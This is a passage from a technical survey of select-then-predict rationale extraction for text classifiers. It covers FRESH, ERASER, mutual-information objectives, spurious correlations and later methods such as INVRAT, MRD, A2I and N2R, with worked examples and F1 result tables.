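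For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues replaced both stages with BERT and called the result BERT-to-BERT. Compared with their version of the older pipeline, this raised the label score from 47 to 71 on the clinical trials and from 69 to 88 on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia pages. The selector trains on the marked sentences and a random sample of unmarked ones. The predictor trains on the same marked sentences, not on the selector's output. DeYoung and colleagues describe this as a type of teacher forcing, which means training a model on correct intermediate results instead of its own.

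### The mismatch at test time

Teacher forcing trains the predictor on evidence that people marked, and people don't mark hyphens, so the predictor doesn't learn to rely on them. But it also means the predictor trains only on good evidence. At test time it gets whatever the selector picks, and it has no label for "this sentence does not answer the question". A predictor trained on phrases like "acting is truly superb" will still return positive or negative if the selector gives it "The plot is".

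DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence Inference 2.0*, measured the performance lost to selection errors on an enlarged version of the clinical trial data. Their selector scored every sentence in an article and passed on the highest-scoring one. It found the right sentence about two-thirds of the time, and the whole pipeline had a label F1 of 78. When the predictor was given a sentence marked by a doctor instead, the F1 was 84.

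The six-point gap is small, given that the selector misses a third of the time. If the predictor had guessed among the three labels after each miss, the score would have been closer to 67. The likely reason is that articles repeat their findings, so an unmarked sentence can still contain the answer. In the newly collected data, the abstract alone was enough to answer 48% of the questions, although 63% of the marked passages were outside it.

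The pipeline needed the question mainly to find the evidence. Without the question, its score fell to 51, but a predictor that received a marked sentence and no question still scored 80.

Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, tested how accurate a classifier is when its evidence is wrong. The classifier receives a short financial passage that contains a contradiction, along with the two conflicting statements as extracts, and names which of 11 types the contradiction is. Language models wrote the passages and marked the conflicting statements. The researchers trained the classifier on the marked extracts and varied the extracts at test time. Accuracy was 65.3% with the marked extracts, 63.3% with extracts picked by a trained selector, and 51.5% with random extracts of the same length. A separate classifier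 trained and tested without extracts scored 61.9%.

So bad extracts were much worse than none, even though the classifier could still read the whole passage. A select-then-predict model receives only the extract, so it may lose more accuracy. The selector's extracts also stopped helping when Kumar and colleagues made sure that no test passage shared its source text with a training passage. Accuracy was then 63.0% with or without them.

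Having people mark evidence is also expensive. Lehman and colleagues paid doctors about $1.84 to write, answer and check each question. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) uses a group of large models instead of human annotators. The large models label the sentences of each report, and a smaller model learns from these labels to extract evidence word for word. A separate classifier then predicts from the extract, alone or together with the full report. This removes the cost of human annotation, but the selector can learn the large models' mistakes.

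### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoid both the marked evidence and the mismatch with FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), a method that uses three models. The first two together act as the selector.

The first model in FRESH is an ordinary BERT classifier that learns to predict labels from full texts. FRESH discards the classifier's predictions and keeps only an importance score for each token. Jain and colleagues tried computing these scores from gradients and from attention weights. For the attention scores, they took the weights from BERT's start-of-text token to every other token in the second-to-last layer and averaged them over that layer's attention heads.

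The second model, the extractor, turns the scores into a mask. It can be a simple rule. Suppose that the film review gets these scores and the rationale may have four tokens:

| Token | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | truly | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are. Here it selects "thin", "acting", "truly" and "superb". The contiguous rule keeps the run of four adjacent tokens with the highest total score. Here it selects "acting is truly superb", which totals 0.55, over "thin but the acting", which totals 0.44. The top-k rationale has a higher total, 0.72, but it reads as if the acting were thin. Jain and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales, rounded to the nearest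 10% of the text. For datasets without human rationales, they used 20%.

The extractor can also be a neural network that learns to reproduce these masks. This did not improve the results by itself, but it let Jain and colleagues add human rationales to the extractor's training data. The human rationales helped a little on the clinical trials and not at all on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages.

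The third model is the predictor, a new BERT classifier trained only on extracts. The same procedure produces the extracts at test time, so the predictor learns from the kind of input it will later receive, including poor selections. The scores are fixed before the predictor starts training, so the two stages cannot interlock.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

FRESH does not need faithful importance scores because it uses them only to choose which words to keep. It can therefore use attention weights, even though they are a doubtful guide to what a classifier used. The rationale is faithful by construction only in the sense that the predictor receives no other text, which would also be true of words picked at random.

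The claim is therefore only that, once the rationale is fixed, the words outside it cannot change the predictor's output. Those words can still affect the label through the selector, since replacing "thin" with "gripping" might have changed the scores and therefore the selected words. It is also unclear which parts of the rationale the predictor uses. Given "acting is truly superb", it might rely on "superb" alone or on all four words. Jain and colleagues concede that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the rationale, and that their approach cannot readily explain why the selector chose it.

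The scores also describe a different classifier from the one that gives the label. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* raises a related objection to models that train the predictor on rationales, arguing that the predictor keeps changing and so never matches the one that the rationales were trained to explain. In FRESH, the classifier that the scores describe doesn't keep changing, but at best the scores show what mattered to that classifier, and its predictions aren't used.

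DeYoung and colleagues similarly regarded select-then-predict models in general as inherently faithful, so they reported only the models' label scores and agreement with human rationales. They inferred faithfulness from the design instead of measuring it, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued against.

### How much accuracy FRESH keeps

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a full-text classifier and the joint model of Lei and colleagues, using BERT in all three. The table gives the average macro F1 over five training runs with different random seeds, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. For FRESH and the joint model, it shows the variant with the best average.

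| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 90 (89–90) | 81 (80–82) | 74 (47–84) |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 94 (94–94) | 91 (90–91) | 92 (90–92) |
| Evidence Inference (trial abstracts) | 10% | 73 (73–78) | 68 (59–73) | 53 (45–56) |
| Movies (whole reviews) | 30% | 95 (93–97) | 94 (93–95) | 87 (80–91) |
| MultiRC (questions on passages) | 20% | 68 (68–69) | 67 (66–67) | 64 (61–65) |

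FRESH averaged higher than the joint model on every dataset except AGNews. On Evidence Inference, Movies and MultiRC, FRESH's worst run beat the joint model's best. On SST, the joint model's best run, at 84, beat every FRESH run, but FRESH averaged higher because it was reliable, while the joint model sometimes failed badly.

The joint model also needed a search over 20 settings of its two penalties, and with many of them it selected the whole text or nothing. Jain and colleagues cut the joint model's rationales to the required length at test time for comparison. They fine-tuned only the top two layers of BERT, which they suggest may particularly hurt methods like HardKuma, which scored only 60 on SST. So the results are good evidence that FRESH is easier to train, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned joint model could do.

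The amount of text kept affects what these scores show. SST sentences average 17 tokens, so a 20% extract is three or four words, and FRESH loses nine points. Film reviews average 728 tokens, so a 30% extract is more than 200 tokens. A score of 94 from an extract that long does not show that the selector chose well, because people in Jain and colleagues' user study labelled 84% of the reviews correctly after reading a random passage of the same length.

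Later work found that much of the drop in performance on SST came from the choice of importance scores. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) trained FRESH with five scoring methods, again keeping 20% of each SST sentence. Plain attention gave a macro F1 of 81.1, close to the original result. Scaled attention, which multiplies each weight by its gradient, gave 87.7, compared with 90.1 for the full text. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, gave 76.8. Scaled attention reached 88.9 after they trained the scoring classifier to be less sensitive to small changes in its input and to align its attention with its importance scores.

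The differences were larger on IMDB film reviews, where FRESH kept 2% of the text. It scored 87.9 with scaled attention and 59.7 with integrated gradients, compared with 91.1 for the full text. Both versions are equally faithful by construction, so faithfulness is not a basis for choosing between them.

### Choosing a sentence without marked evidence

In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) described how to learn rationales without human annotations or a separate scoring model. They split each text into sentences and have a single BERT model try to solve the task from each sentence separately. If the task includes a question or a claim, the model reads it with each sentence and once without any sentence.

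For each sentence i the model outputs a raw score for every label. The highest of these is its confidence c_i, and comparing the scores with the correct label gives a loss l_i. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

w_i = exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ)

total loss = Σ w_i l_i

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident sentence. The weights must sum to 1, because otherwise the model could reduce the total without limit by giving every sentence a large negative confidence. As it is, the total is low only if the model is confident about sentences that lead to the correct label. One FEVER claim says that Joan Crawford had four marriages. With invented scores for three sentences from the page and τ = 1, the calculation looks like this:

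| Sentence | "Supported" | "Refuted" | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford married four times. | 3.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| A sentence about photographs | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A sentence about Crawford's children | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The weighted loss is 0.12, compared with 0.48 for a plain average. A wrong prediction about the children adds little to the loss as long as the model's confidence in it is low. At test time, the sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and that prediction becomes the label. The same network selects and predicts, and it was trained on both good and bad sentences, so it avoids the pipeline's mismatch.

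Glockner and colleagues compared this model with a full-text classifier and with ERASER's BERT-to-BERT pipeline. They also trained a version of their own model with human rationales. The macro F1 scores for the labels were:

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.2 | 67.3 | 90.1 |
| Pipeline, human rationales | 87.7 | 63.3 | 86.0 |
| One sentence, no human rationales | 90.1 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
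| One sentence, human rationales | 90.7 | 67.4 | 85.6 |

On FEVER, the model without human rationales did as well as the full-text classifier and nearly as well as the version that had them. On Movies, the model without human rationales was barely better than guessing, and its scores had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs.

Evidence is distributed differently in the two tasks. For almost 99% of the FEVER training claims, one sentence is enough, and a page contains evidence for the claim or against it, but not both. A film review usually contains both praise and criticism. In one negative review, the critic praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences, then writes that "the film ultimately fails". Suppose a positive review says "The plot is thin. The acting is truly superb." If the model is equally confident that the first sentence is negative and the second positive,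 half of the weight falls on a wrong answer. The model can reduce the loss only by becoming less sure that a thin plot is a bad sign, but it needs to know this to classify negative reviews. In practice, it recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. Glockner and colleagues also blame the small training set of 1,600 reviews and the greater length of the reviews.

A single sentence can be enough to classify a film review if the model is trained to select the right one. The pipeline scored 86.0 from one sentence because it had been trained on human rationales to find sentences that reflect the overall verdict. FRESH scored 94 without human rationales, but its extracts contained 30% of the text and could combine words from anywhere in the review. One sentence out of about 37 is roughly 3%.

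On MultiRC, the one-sentence models came close to the full-text classifier, even though the human rationales there always contain at least two sentences, so no single sentence should be enough. Glockner and colleagues found that the models favoured sentences that shared words with the proposed answer. They then sorted the 4,848 test items by how many of three one-sentence models had solved them. The full-text classifier scored 93.3 on the items that all three had solved and 11.8 on the items that none had. It was apparently relying on much the same shortcuts.

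A model can select a correct sentence without using it properly. Some phrases in FEVER claims are strongly associated with one label, so Glockner and colleagues also tested their models on claims designed to make such phrases useless for prediction. The score fell to 65.1 without human rationales and 67.8 with them. Reading sentences separately also loses context. For example, "Her first three marriages ended in divorce" does not identify the woman. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend showing the selected sentence in its original context when the method is used in practice.

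## What the selector is rewarded for, and how it picks misleading text

Glockner and colleagues' one-sentence models relied on shortcuts, and nothing in their training discouraged it. Unless a selector learns from human rationales, its reward depends only on how well the predictor performs on the selected text. Text that often appears with a label can therefore be rewarded as much as text that justifies it.

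### Mutual information

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, describe the usual objective as maximum mutual information. With Y for the label and Z for the rationale, the selector should

maximise I(Y; Z), subject to |Z| ≤ k

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here k is the length limit, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. A rationale that always determines the label therefore has a mutual information of 1 bit, and one unrelated to the label has 0.

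Nobody can compute H(Y | Z) directly for real text, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each possible rationale. Training uses the predictor's cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. The two are related by

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + KL(P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z))

where Ŷ is the predictor's output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match. For a perfect predictor, cross-entropy equals H(Y | Z), and since H(Y) is fixed, minimising one maximises I(Y; Z). With an imperfect predictor, the selector can also lower the loss by choosing text that this particular predictor handles well, which is how interlocking starts.

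The objective is still in use, for graphs as well as text. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) states it with part of the graph in place of the rationale.

### When the wrong text predicts better

Suppose that half of a set of beer reviews have a positive rating for aroma. Each review has one sentence about the smell and one with the overall verdict. Descriptions of smell can be hard to interpret (a reviewer may mean "funk" as praise), so the smell sentence matches the rating in only 80% of reviews. The verdict, which the reviewer writes with the ratings in mind, matches in 90%. With these invented figures, and errors equally common in both directions, the calculation is:

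| Selected sentence | Matches the rating | H(Y given Z) | I(Y; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Overall verdict | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the length limit allows only one sentence, the objective favours the verdict, even though the verdict is not the reason for the aroma rating. The verdict's link with the rating is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data that predicts the label without being a reason for it.

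In Chang and colleagues' example, the smell comment in a review influences the rating, the rating influences the overall verdict, and the palate comment has no direct link to the rating but correlates with the smell comment and the verdict. They choose the probabilities so that each of the three parts predicts the rating with 90% accuracy. The objective therefore has no basis for preferring the smell comment.

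Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* in which the real reason predicts the label better than a spurious feature does. A reputable brand tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good, so comments on taste predict the appearance rating with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 90% for comments on appearance. Their mutual information with the rating is 0.20 bits and 0.53 bits respectively. The paper argues that a spurious feature cannot be more informative than the real reason, because its connection with the label passes through that reason. This is true of their example but not of the overall verdict, which reflects the rating directly.

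Even a weaker spurious feature can mislead the selector during training. A selector that starts by picking noise can lower its loss by picking more of the taste comments, and it may get stuck on them before it finds the appearance comments.

The problem is severe in the BeerAdvocate reviews, where Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings of different aspects. Most later papers used the less correlated subset that Lei and colleagues chose, but Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 reviews from the more correlated half of the data. With 20 words selected, the 2016 model's rationales for appearance had an F1 of only 12.3 against the human annotations, but its accuracy was still 77.7% on validation reviews from the less correlated half.

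### Penalising evidence in the complement

The earliest of the altered objectives looks at the text that the selector leaves out. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second predictor, which tries to predict the label from the complement. If L_p is the loss of the ordinary predictor and L_c the loss of the complement predictor, the selector minimises

L_p + λ max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

plus penalties on length and breaks. The second term is zero only if the complement predictor's loss is higher than the ordinary predictor's by at least h.

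In the film review example with h = 0.5, suppose the selector picks "acting is truly superb", and the losses are 0.05 for the rationale (L_p) and 0.70 for the complement (L_c). The extra term is then zero. If the selector instead picks "the" as a signal for "positive", L_p may still be 0.05, but L_c is also about 0.05 because the complement now contains "truly superb". The extra term rises to 0.5, so the selector no longer benefits from using the signal.

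One beer review describes a cloudy, yellow beer that "looks pretty gross". The 2016 model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two occurrences of "no". The full version of the new model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which is much closer to what a person would mark.

Complement control discourages useless and incomplete rationales, but it does not stop the selector from picking spuriously correlated text and can encourage the selector to pick it. If a palate comment predicts the aroma rating, leaving it in the complement lowers L_c, so the selector is rewarded for including it in the rationale. On the correlated beer reviews, Chang and colleagues found that complement control raised F1 by only one to two points over the 2016 model with 20-word rationales. With 10 or 30 words, its F1 ranged from 15 points lower to 12 points higher than the 2016 model's.

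### A rationale for each label

A review often contains evidence for both labels. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector trained to find evidence for whichever label it receives as input. For the review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", it should pick "acting is truly superb" for "positive" and "plot is thin" for "negative".

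Their method, CAR, trains two selectors and a discriminator for each label. For "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and the other on negative reviews, and both look for text that seems to come from a positive review. The discriminator d estimates the probability that a rationale came from a positive review, by minimising

−p(positive) E[log d(Z₁)] − p(negative) E[log(1 − d(Z₂))]

where Z₁ is a rationale from a positive review and Z₂ one from a negative review. Both selectors are rewarded for a high value of d.

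Chang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which words occur and are selected independently. The best strategy for the second selector is to copy the first as far as its reviews allow. If the first selects word i in a share a_i of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share b_i of negative reviews, the second should select it in a share

min(a_i, b_i)

Suppose "superb" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. If the first selector picks it whenever it occurs, the second can do so in only 2% of its reviews. If the labels are equally common, the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a review is positive, on seeing "superb", is 0.20/0.22, or 0.91. For a comma that occurs in 95% of both kinds of review, the estimate is 0.5, because the second selector can pick it just as often. The first selector therefore gains nothing by picking punctuation.

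This objective is closely related to mutual information, which is a sum of one term per label:

I(Y; Z) = Σ_y p(y) E[log(p(Z | y)/p(Z)) | Y = y]

CAR in effect maximises each label's term separately, and can replace the logarithm with other functions. But it still rewards selecting spurious text that correlates with the label. For example, words about palate are more common in reviews with a good aroma rating.

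CAR's results were mixed. Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper on rationale-input alignment reprints the CAR paper's F1 scores for hotel reviews. CAR scored 51.7 for location, 41.1 for service and 33.9 for cleanliness, compared with 48.6, 39.1 and 33.0 for the 2016 model. On beer reviews, CAR was three to four points better for appearance and palate, but it scored 40.1 for aroma, compared with the 2016 model's 57.3. CAR also needs a label to select anything, so it does not produce a prediction by itself.

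### Charging for information

A length limit treats all words alike. The information bottleneck instead charges the selector for how much the rationale reveals about the input:

maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where β sets the price. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, optimise a bound on this objective with a selector that picks whole sentences. In the usual form of such a bound, the loss is

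cross-entropy + β KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))

where p(z | x) is the selector's distribution over masks and r(z) is a fixed prior distribution, for example one that selects each sentence with probability 0.2. Giving a sentence a probability of 0.2 then costs nothing, while 0.9 costs about 1.15β. The selector should pay that price only for a sentence that lowers the prediction loss by more. The researcher controls the length of the rationale by choosing the prior.

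The information bottleneck addresses the trade-off between short rationales and accurate predictions. It does not favor a sentence about smell over an equally short verdict, because both receive the same penalty and the verdict may predict better. With BERT and about 10% of the text selected, the bottleneck had an F1 of 32.9 for beer appearance and 37.7 for aroma, compared with 25.2 and 32.0 for the 2016 model. Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper reprints these figures from another group's experiments.

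### Comparing environments

The training process needs more information to distinguish a reason from a spurious correlation. Chang and colleagues (2020) get it by dividing the data into environments, which are groups of texts in which different features are common. They suggest grouping beer reviews by brand. If the smell comment is the real reason for the rating, its relationship to the rating should be the same for every brand, while the palate comment's relationship to the rating may change.

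They show this with the three-way tie. In the first environment, half of the smell comments are positive, and each of the three parts predicts a positive rating with a probability of 0.9. In the second, 60% of the smell comments are positive. The probability of a positive rating given a positive smell comment is still 0.9, but it rises to 0.926 given a positive verdict and to 0.912 given a positive palate comment. The new objective is

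maximise I(Y; Z), subject to H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

where E is the environment. The condition says that once somebody knows the rationale, knowing the environment does not help to predict the label.

To train such a model, which they call INVRAT, Chang and colleagues use two predictors. One sees only the rationale and has the loss L_i. The other also sees which environment the text came from and has the loss L_e. The selector minimises

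L_i + λ max(L_i − L_e, 0)

so it pays a penalty whenever knowing the environment helps. In the example the differences are only about one to three percentage points, and a real data set might be too small to reveal them.

The two environments for the correlated beer reviews differ in how well the other ratings predict the target rating. The table shows rationale F1 at 20 words, with validation accuracy in brackets.

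| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 12.3 (77.7%) | 34.3 (78.9%) | 21.6 (77.1%) |
| Complement control | 14.5 (82.6%) | 35.8 (83.0%) | 22.6 (79.8%) |
| INVRAT | 53.5 (81.3%) | 42.6 (81.9%) | 48.0 (80.5%) |

For appearance, complement control was slightly more accurate than INVRAT, but complement control's rationales were mostly about something else. Chang and colleagues also asked people to read the rationales and guess which aspect each was about, and people guessed most accurately with INVRAT's.

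The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the environments. Here they came from the ratings of the other aspects, which most data sets don't have. Liu and colleagues (2024) object that dividing the data usefully requires prior knowledge of the spurious features, and cite a theoretical result that no division is likely to remove all of them. INVRAT's advantage was also smaller in the BERT experiments they reprint, at 36.7 against 25.2 for appearance and 33.2 against 32.0 for aroma. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applied the same framework to detecting toxic language, where spurious correlations are a known problem.

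### Text inserted into the input

Selection can protect a classifier from irrelevant or hostile text added to the input, but only if the selector skips that text, since skipped words never reach the predictor. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Howard Chen and colleagues, *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, for the claim that training on rationales can make a predictor more robust. However, a selector trained on mutual information will pick the added text if that text predicted the label during training.

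Chang and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews in 2020. They inserted a comma or a full stop into the reviews, and in the two training environments the choice of mark matched the label 90% and 70% of the time. In the test data it matched only 10% and 30% of the time, so a model that relied on the punctuation would do badly. The 2016 model selected the inserted mark in 78% of the test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.3%, while INVRAT never selected it and had an accuracy of 87.1%.

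Selection alone did not make the model ignore the inserted punctuation. The experiment did not include a full-text classifier, which might also have relied on the punctuation, so it does not show whether selection made the problem better or worse. Chang and colleagues left out complement control because the selector would then have had to select all the punctuation to keep the complement predictor from using it.

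The 2016 model's rationales in this experiment may still have been faithful. If the predictor relied on a comma, a rationale containing the comma correctly revealed a fault in the model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they aim to find text that explains the true relationship between input and label. Someone auditing a classifier needs to see the comma, but the selector needs to avoid it if the classifier is to work on new data.

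### What counts as a better rationale

Since 2022, Wei Liu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology and several colleagues have proposed a series of new objectives. They share Chang and colleagues' aim, and describe their work as explaining the connection between a text and its label rather than the output of a specific model. By "rationale quality" they mean overlap with human rationales, which is all that the F1 scores below measure. A higher score means the rationales are more plausible, but it is not evidence of faithfulness.

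Liu and colleagues (2024) defend overlap with annotations as a measure of whether a rationale is causal, arguing that annotators assign the label by looking at the causal features. This does not fit the beer data well. The drinkers gave the ratings, and annotators later marked which aspect each sentence was about. Strictly speaking, the beer caused both the rating and the sentence. Overlap is still useful because it shows whether the selector found the right topic.

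### Judging a rationale by what its removal changes

Many methods for dealing with spurious correlations, including INVRAT, keep the mutual information objective and add a penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty's weight is hard to set. Ideally, spurious text and noise would have exactly the same loss. If the weight is too small, spurious text still has a lower loss than noise, so the selector can move towards the spurious text. If it is too large, noise can look as good as the real reason.

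They get this result by scoring the complement. If the rationale is Z and the complement is Zᶜ, the selector should

maximise KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Zᶜ))

which is the change in the label probabilities when the rationale is removed. They call this the maximum remaining discrepancy, or MRD. In their example with appearance and taste, the taste comment adds nothing once the appearance comment is known, so removing it changes nothing. The average scores in bits are:

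| Selected text | I(Y; Z) | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance comment | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Taste comment | 0.20 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 |

Under MRD, a selector that starts on noise has no incentive to move towards the taste comment.

The argument assumes that spurious text is connected to the label only through the real reason, but the overall verdict in the earlier example violates that assumption. If the smell sentence and the verdict vary independently given the rating, removing the smell sentence changes the label distribution by 0.10 bits on average, while removing the verdict changes it by 0.36 bits. MRD would therefore select the verdict, as mutual information does.

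Liu and colleagues compared MRD with the 2016 model and several later methods on three beer and three hotel data sets, at three rationale lengths. MRD had the highest average F1 in 17 of the 18 settings. Its largest gain over the strongest competitor, MCD, was for palate with rationales of about 10% of the text, where it scored 63.5 against 53.1. In most settings MRD beat MCD by one to three points. MCD, which came from the same group, minimises KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z)), the difference between the label probabilities given the full text and those given the rationale.

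MRD trains its predictor on full texts and on texts with the rationale removed, but never on the rationale alone. It is therefore not a select-then-predict model in the usual sense, and its design does not guarantee faithful rationales. That guarantee would require training a new predictor on the extracted rationales, as in FRESH.

### Correlations that selection creates

The selector can create spurious correlations that are absent from the data. Suppose every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. If there are equally many positive and negative reviews, and the selector happens to pick a full stop in 60% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones, then 75% of the rationales with a full stop are positive. The predictor can then learn this pattern and reinforce it, as with the hyphens in negative reviews. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*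 (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as confusing P(Y | Z) with P(Y | Z, g), where g is the selector that produced the rationales.

The group's 2023 paper had already found predictors that depended on such patterns. On hotel reviews, the 2016 model's predictor did well with the selected rationales, but when Liu and colleagues gave it complete reviews, the predictor trained on cleanliness labelled all of them negative. The one trained on service recognised only 1% of the positive reviews. Their remedy, DAR, is the method that checks rationales with a frozen full-text classifier. With Ŷᵗ for that classifier's output, the selector minimises

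H_c(Y, Ŷ | Z) + H_c(Y, Ŷᵗ | Z) + Ω(z)

where H_c is cross-entropy and Ω(z) is the penalty on length and breaks. DAR raised F1 on the hotel reviews from 48.6 to 56.0 for location, from 39.1 to 48.4 for service and from 33.0 to 39.5 for cleanliness. However, the frozen classifier learns any spurious correlations that are in the full texts, so DAR mainly helps with those that selection creates.

In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues tried to show how easily such correlations arise. They trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for prediction. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, but one trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, which suggests that the snippets contained little real evidence.

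This experiment is less convincing than it looks. A selector that ignores the label has no obvious way to create a correlation with it, and the first predictor did not do well on validation reviews. That predictor may have memorised the training snippets through ordinary overfitting. The 58% may also be too low, because the second predictor had never seen such short and broken text.

The paper's method, A2I, is more persuasive. It adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. With two labels coded as 0 and 1, and Z_A for the attacker's selection, the attacker minimises

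H_c(1 − Y, f_p(Z_A))

where f_p is the predictor. If the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and succeed. If the predictor has learned that "a very pleasant color" means "positive", the attacker will rarely find such a phrase in a negative review. The predictor's loss includes an extra term,

H_c([0.5, 0.5], f_p(Z_A))

which teaches it to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection.

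An obvious worry is that mixed reviews contain real evidence for the wrong label, and that A2I would teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues reply with a calculation. If a positive phrase is available in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative reviews, the predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase settles at

1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂)

With P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.3, this is 0.875. Even if the phrase is equally common in both, it is 0.75. The predictor becomes less confident but still gives the right label.

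The attacker succeeded very often against the 2016 model, but only about half the time against a model trained with A2I. Some of its early successes may have come from real opposing evidence in mixed reviews, so the success rate doesn't cleanly measure how many meaningless patterns the predictor had learned. F1 on the beer reviews rose in all nine settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. However, all the text experiments used a single random seed, and joint training results can vary a lot between seeds.

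### Finding the rest of the rationale

Mutual information can also lead to incomplete rationales. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, consider a restaurant review that says the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Either statement is enough to predict a positive label. If R₁ is the first and R₂ the second, then in such cases

I(Y; R₂ | R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂)

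so the second statement is worth less once the selector has found the first. The predictor's output function adds to the problem. Suppose each statement raises the predictor's raw score for "positive" by 3. The first takes the score from 0 to 3 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.05. The second takes it from 3 to 6, but lowers the loss by less than 0.05. The selector gets almost no signal to include it.

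To test whether this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the words in the human rationales for beer aroma with random words from the rest of the review, then gave these mixtures to the 2016 model's trained predictor. Adding more correct words improved accuracy and loss much more slowly once more than about 60% of the words came from the human rationale.

Their alternative, N2R, rewards the selector for the size of the predictor's internal representation of the rationale. The selector minimises

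−log ‖Enc(Z)‖

where Enc(Z) is the list of numbers that the predictor's encoder produces, and ‖ ‖ is its length as a vector. The idea comes from research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A trained network tends to respond strongly to features it has learned to use, and weakly to unfamiliar ones. In the experiment with mixed rationales, the vector's length grew faster as the share of correct words rose, so the reward did not level off. The predictor still trains on cross-entropy.

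The table shows average F1 over five random seeds, with about 15% of the text selected. The last column shows results for N2R combined with the usual mutual-information objective.

| Data set | 2016 model | A2I | N2R | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

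The combined objective did best on all four. This makes sense if mutual information is more useful early in training, when the selector has found little of the evidence, and the vector's length is more useful later. A2I's gains over the 2016 model were 0.3 to 1.8 points here, much smaller than most of those in its own paper. The rationale lengths differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but the smaller gains here are a reason to doubt the larger single-seed ones.

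N2R does not prevent the selector from picking misleading text. The length of the vector depends on what the predictor has learned to use, so if it has learned to use the palate comment, that comment will presumably produce a long vector too.

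## Scoring rationales against human annotation

The F1 scores for beer and hotel reviews measure how closely a model's rationale matches the text that annotators marked. With ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), DeYoung and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to seven datasets. They converted existing labels and human rationales to one format so that researchers could compare models on the same tasks.

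| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Annotators marked | All evidence marked? | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | What a clinical trial found | 4,761 | Sentences | In part of the test data | – |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | Passages | In part of the test data | 0.62 |
| Movies | Positive or negative film review | 774 | Phrases | In all the test data | 0.71 |
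| FEVER | Does Wikipedia support or refute a claim? | 327 | Sentences | More or less | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is an answer about a passage true? | 303 | Sentences | More or less | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 28 | Words and phrases | More or less | 0.62 |
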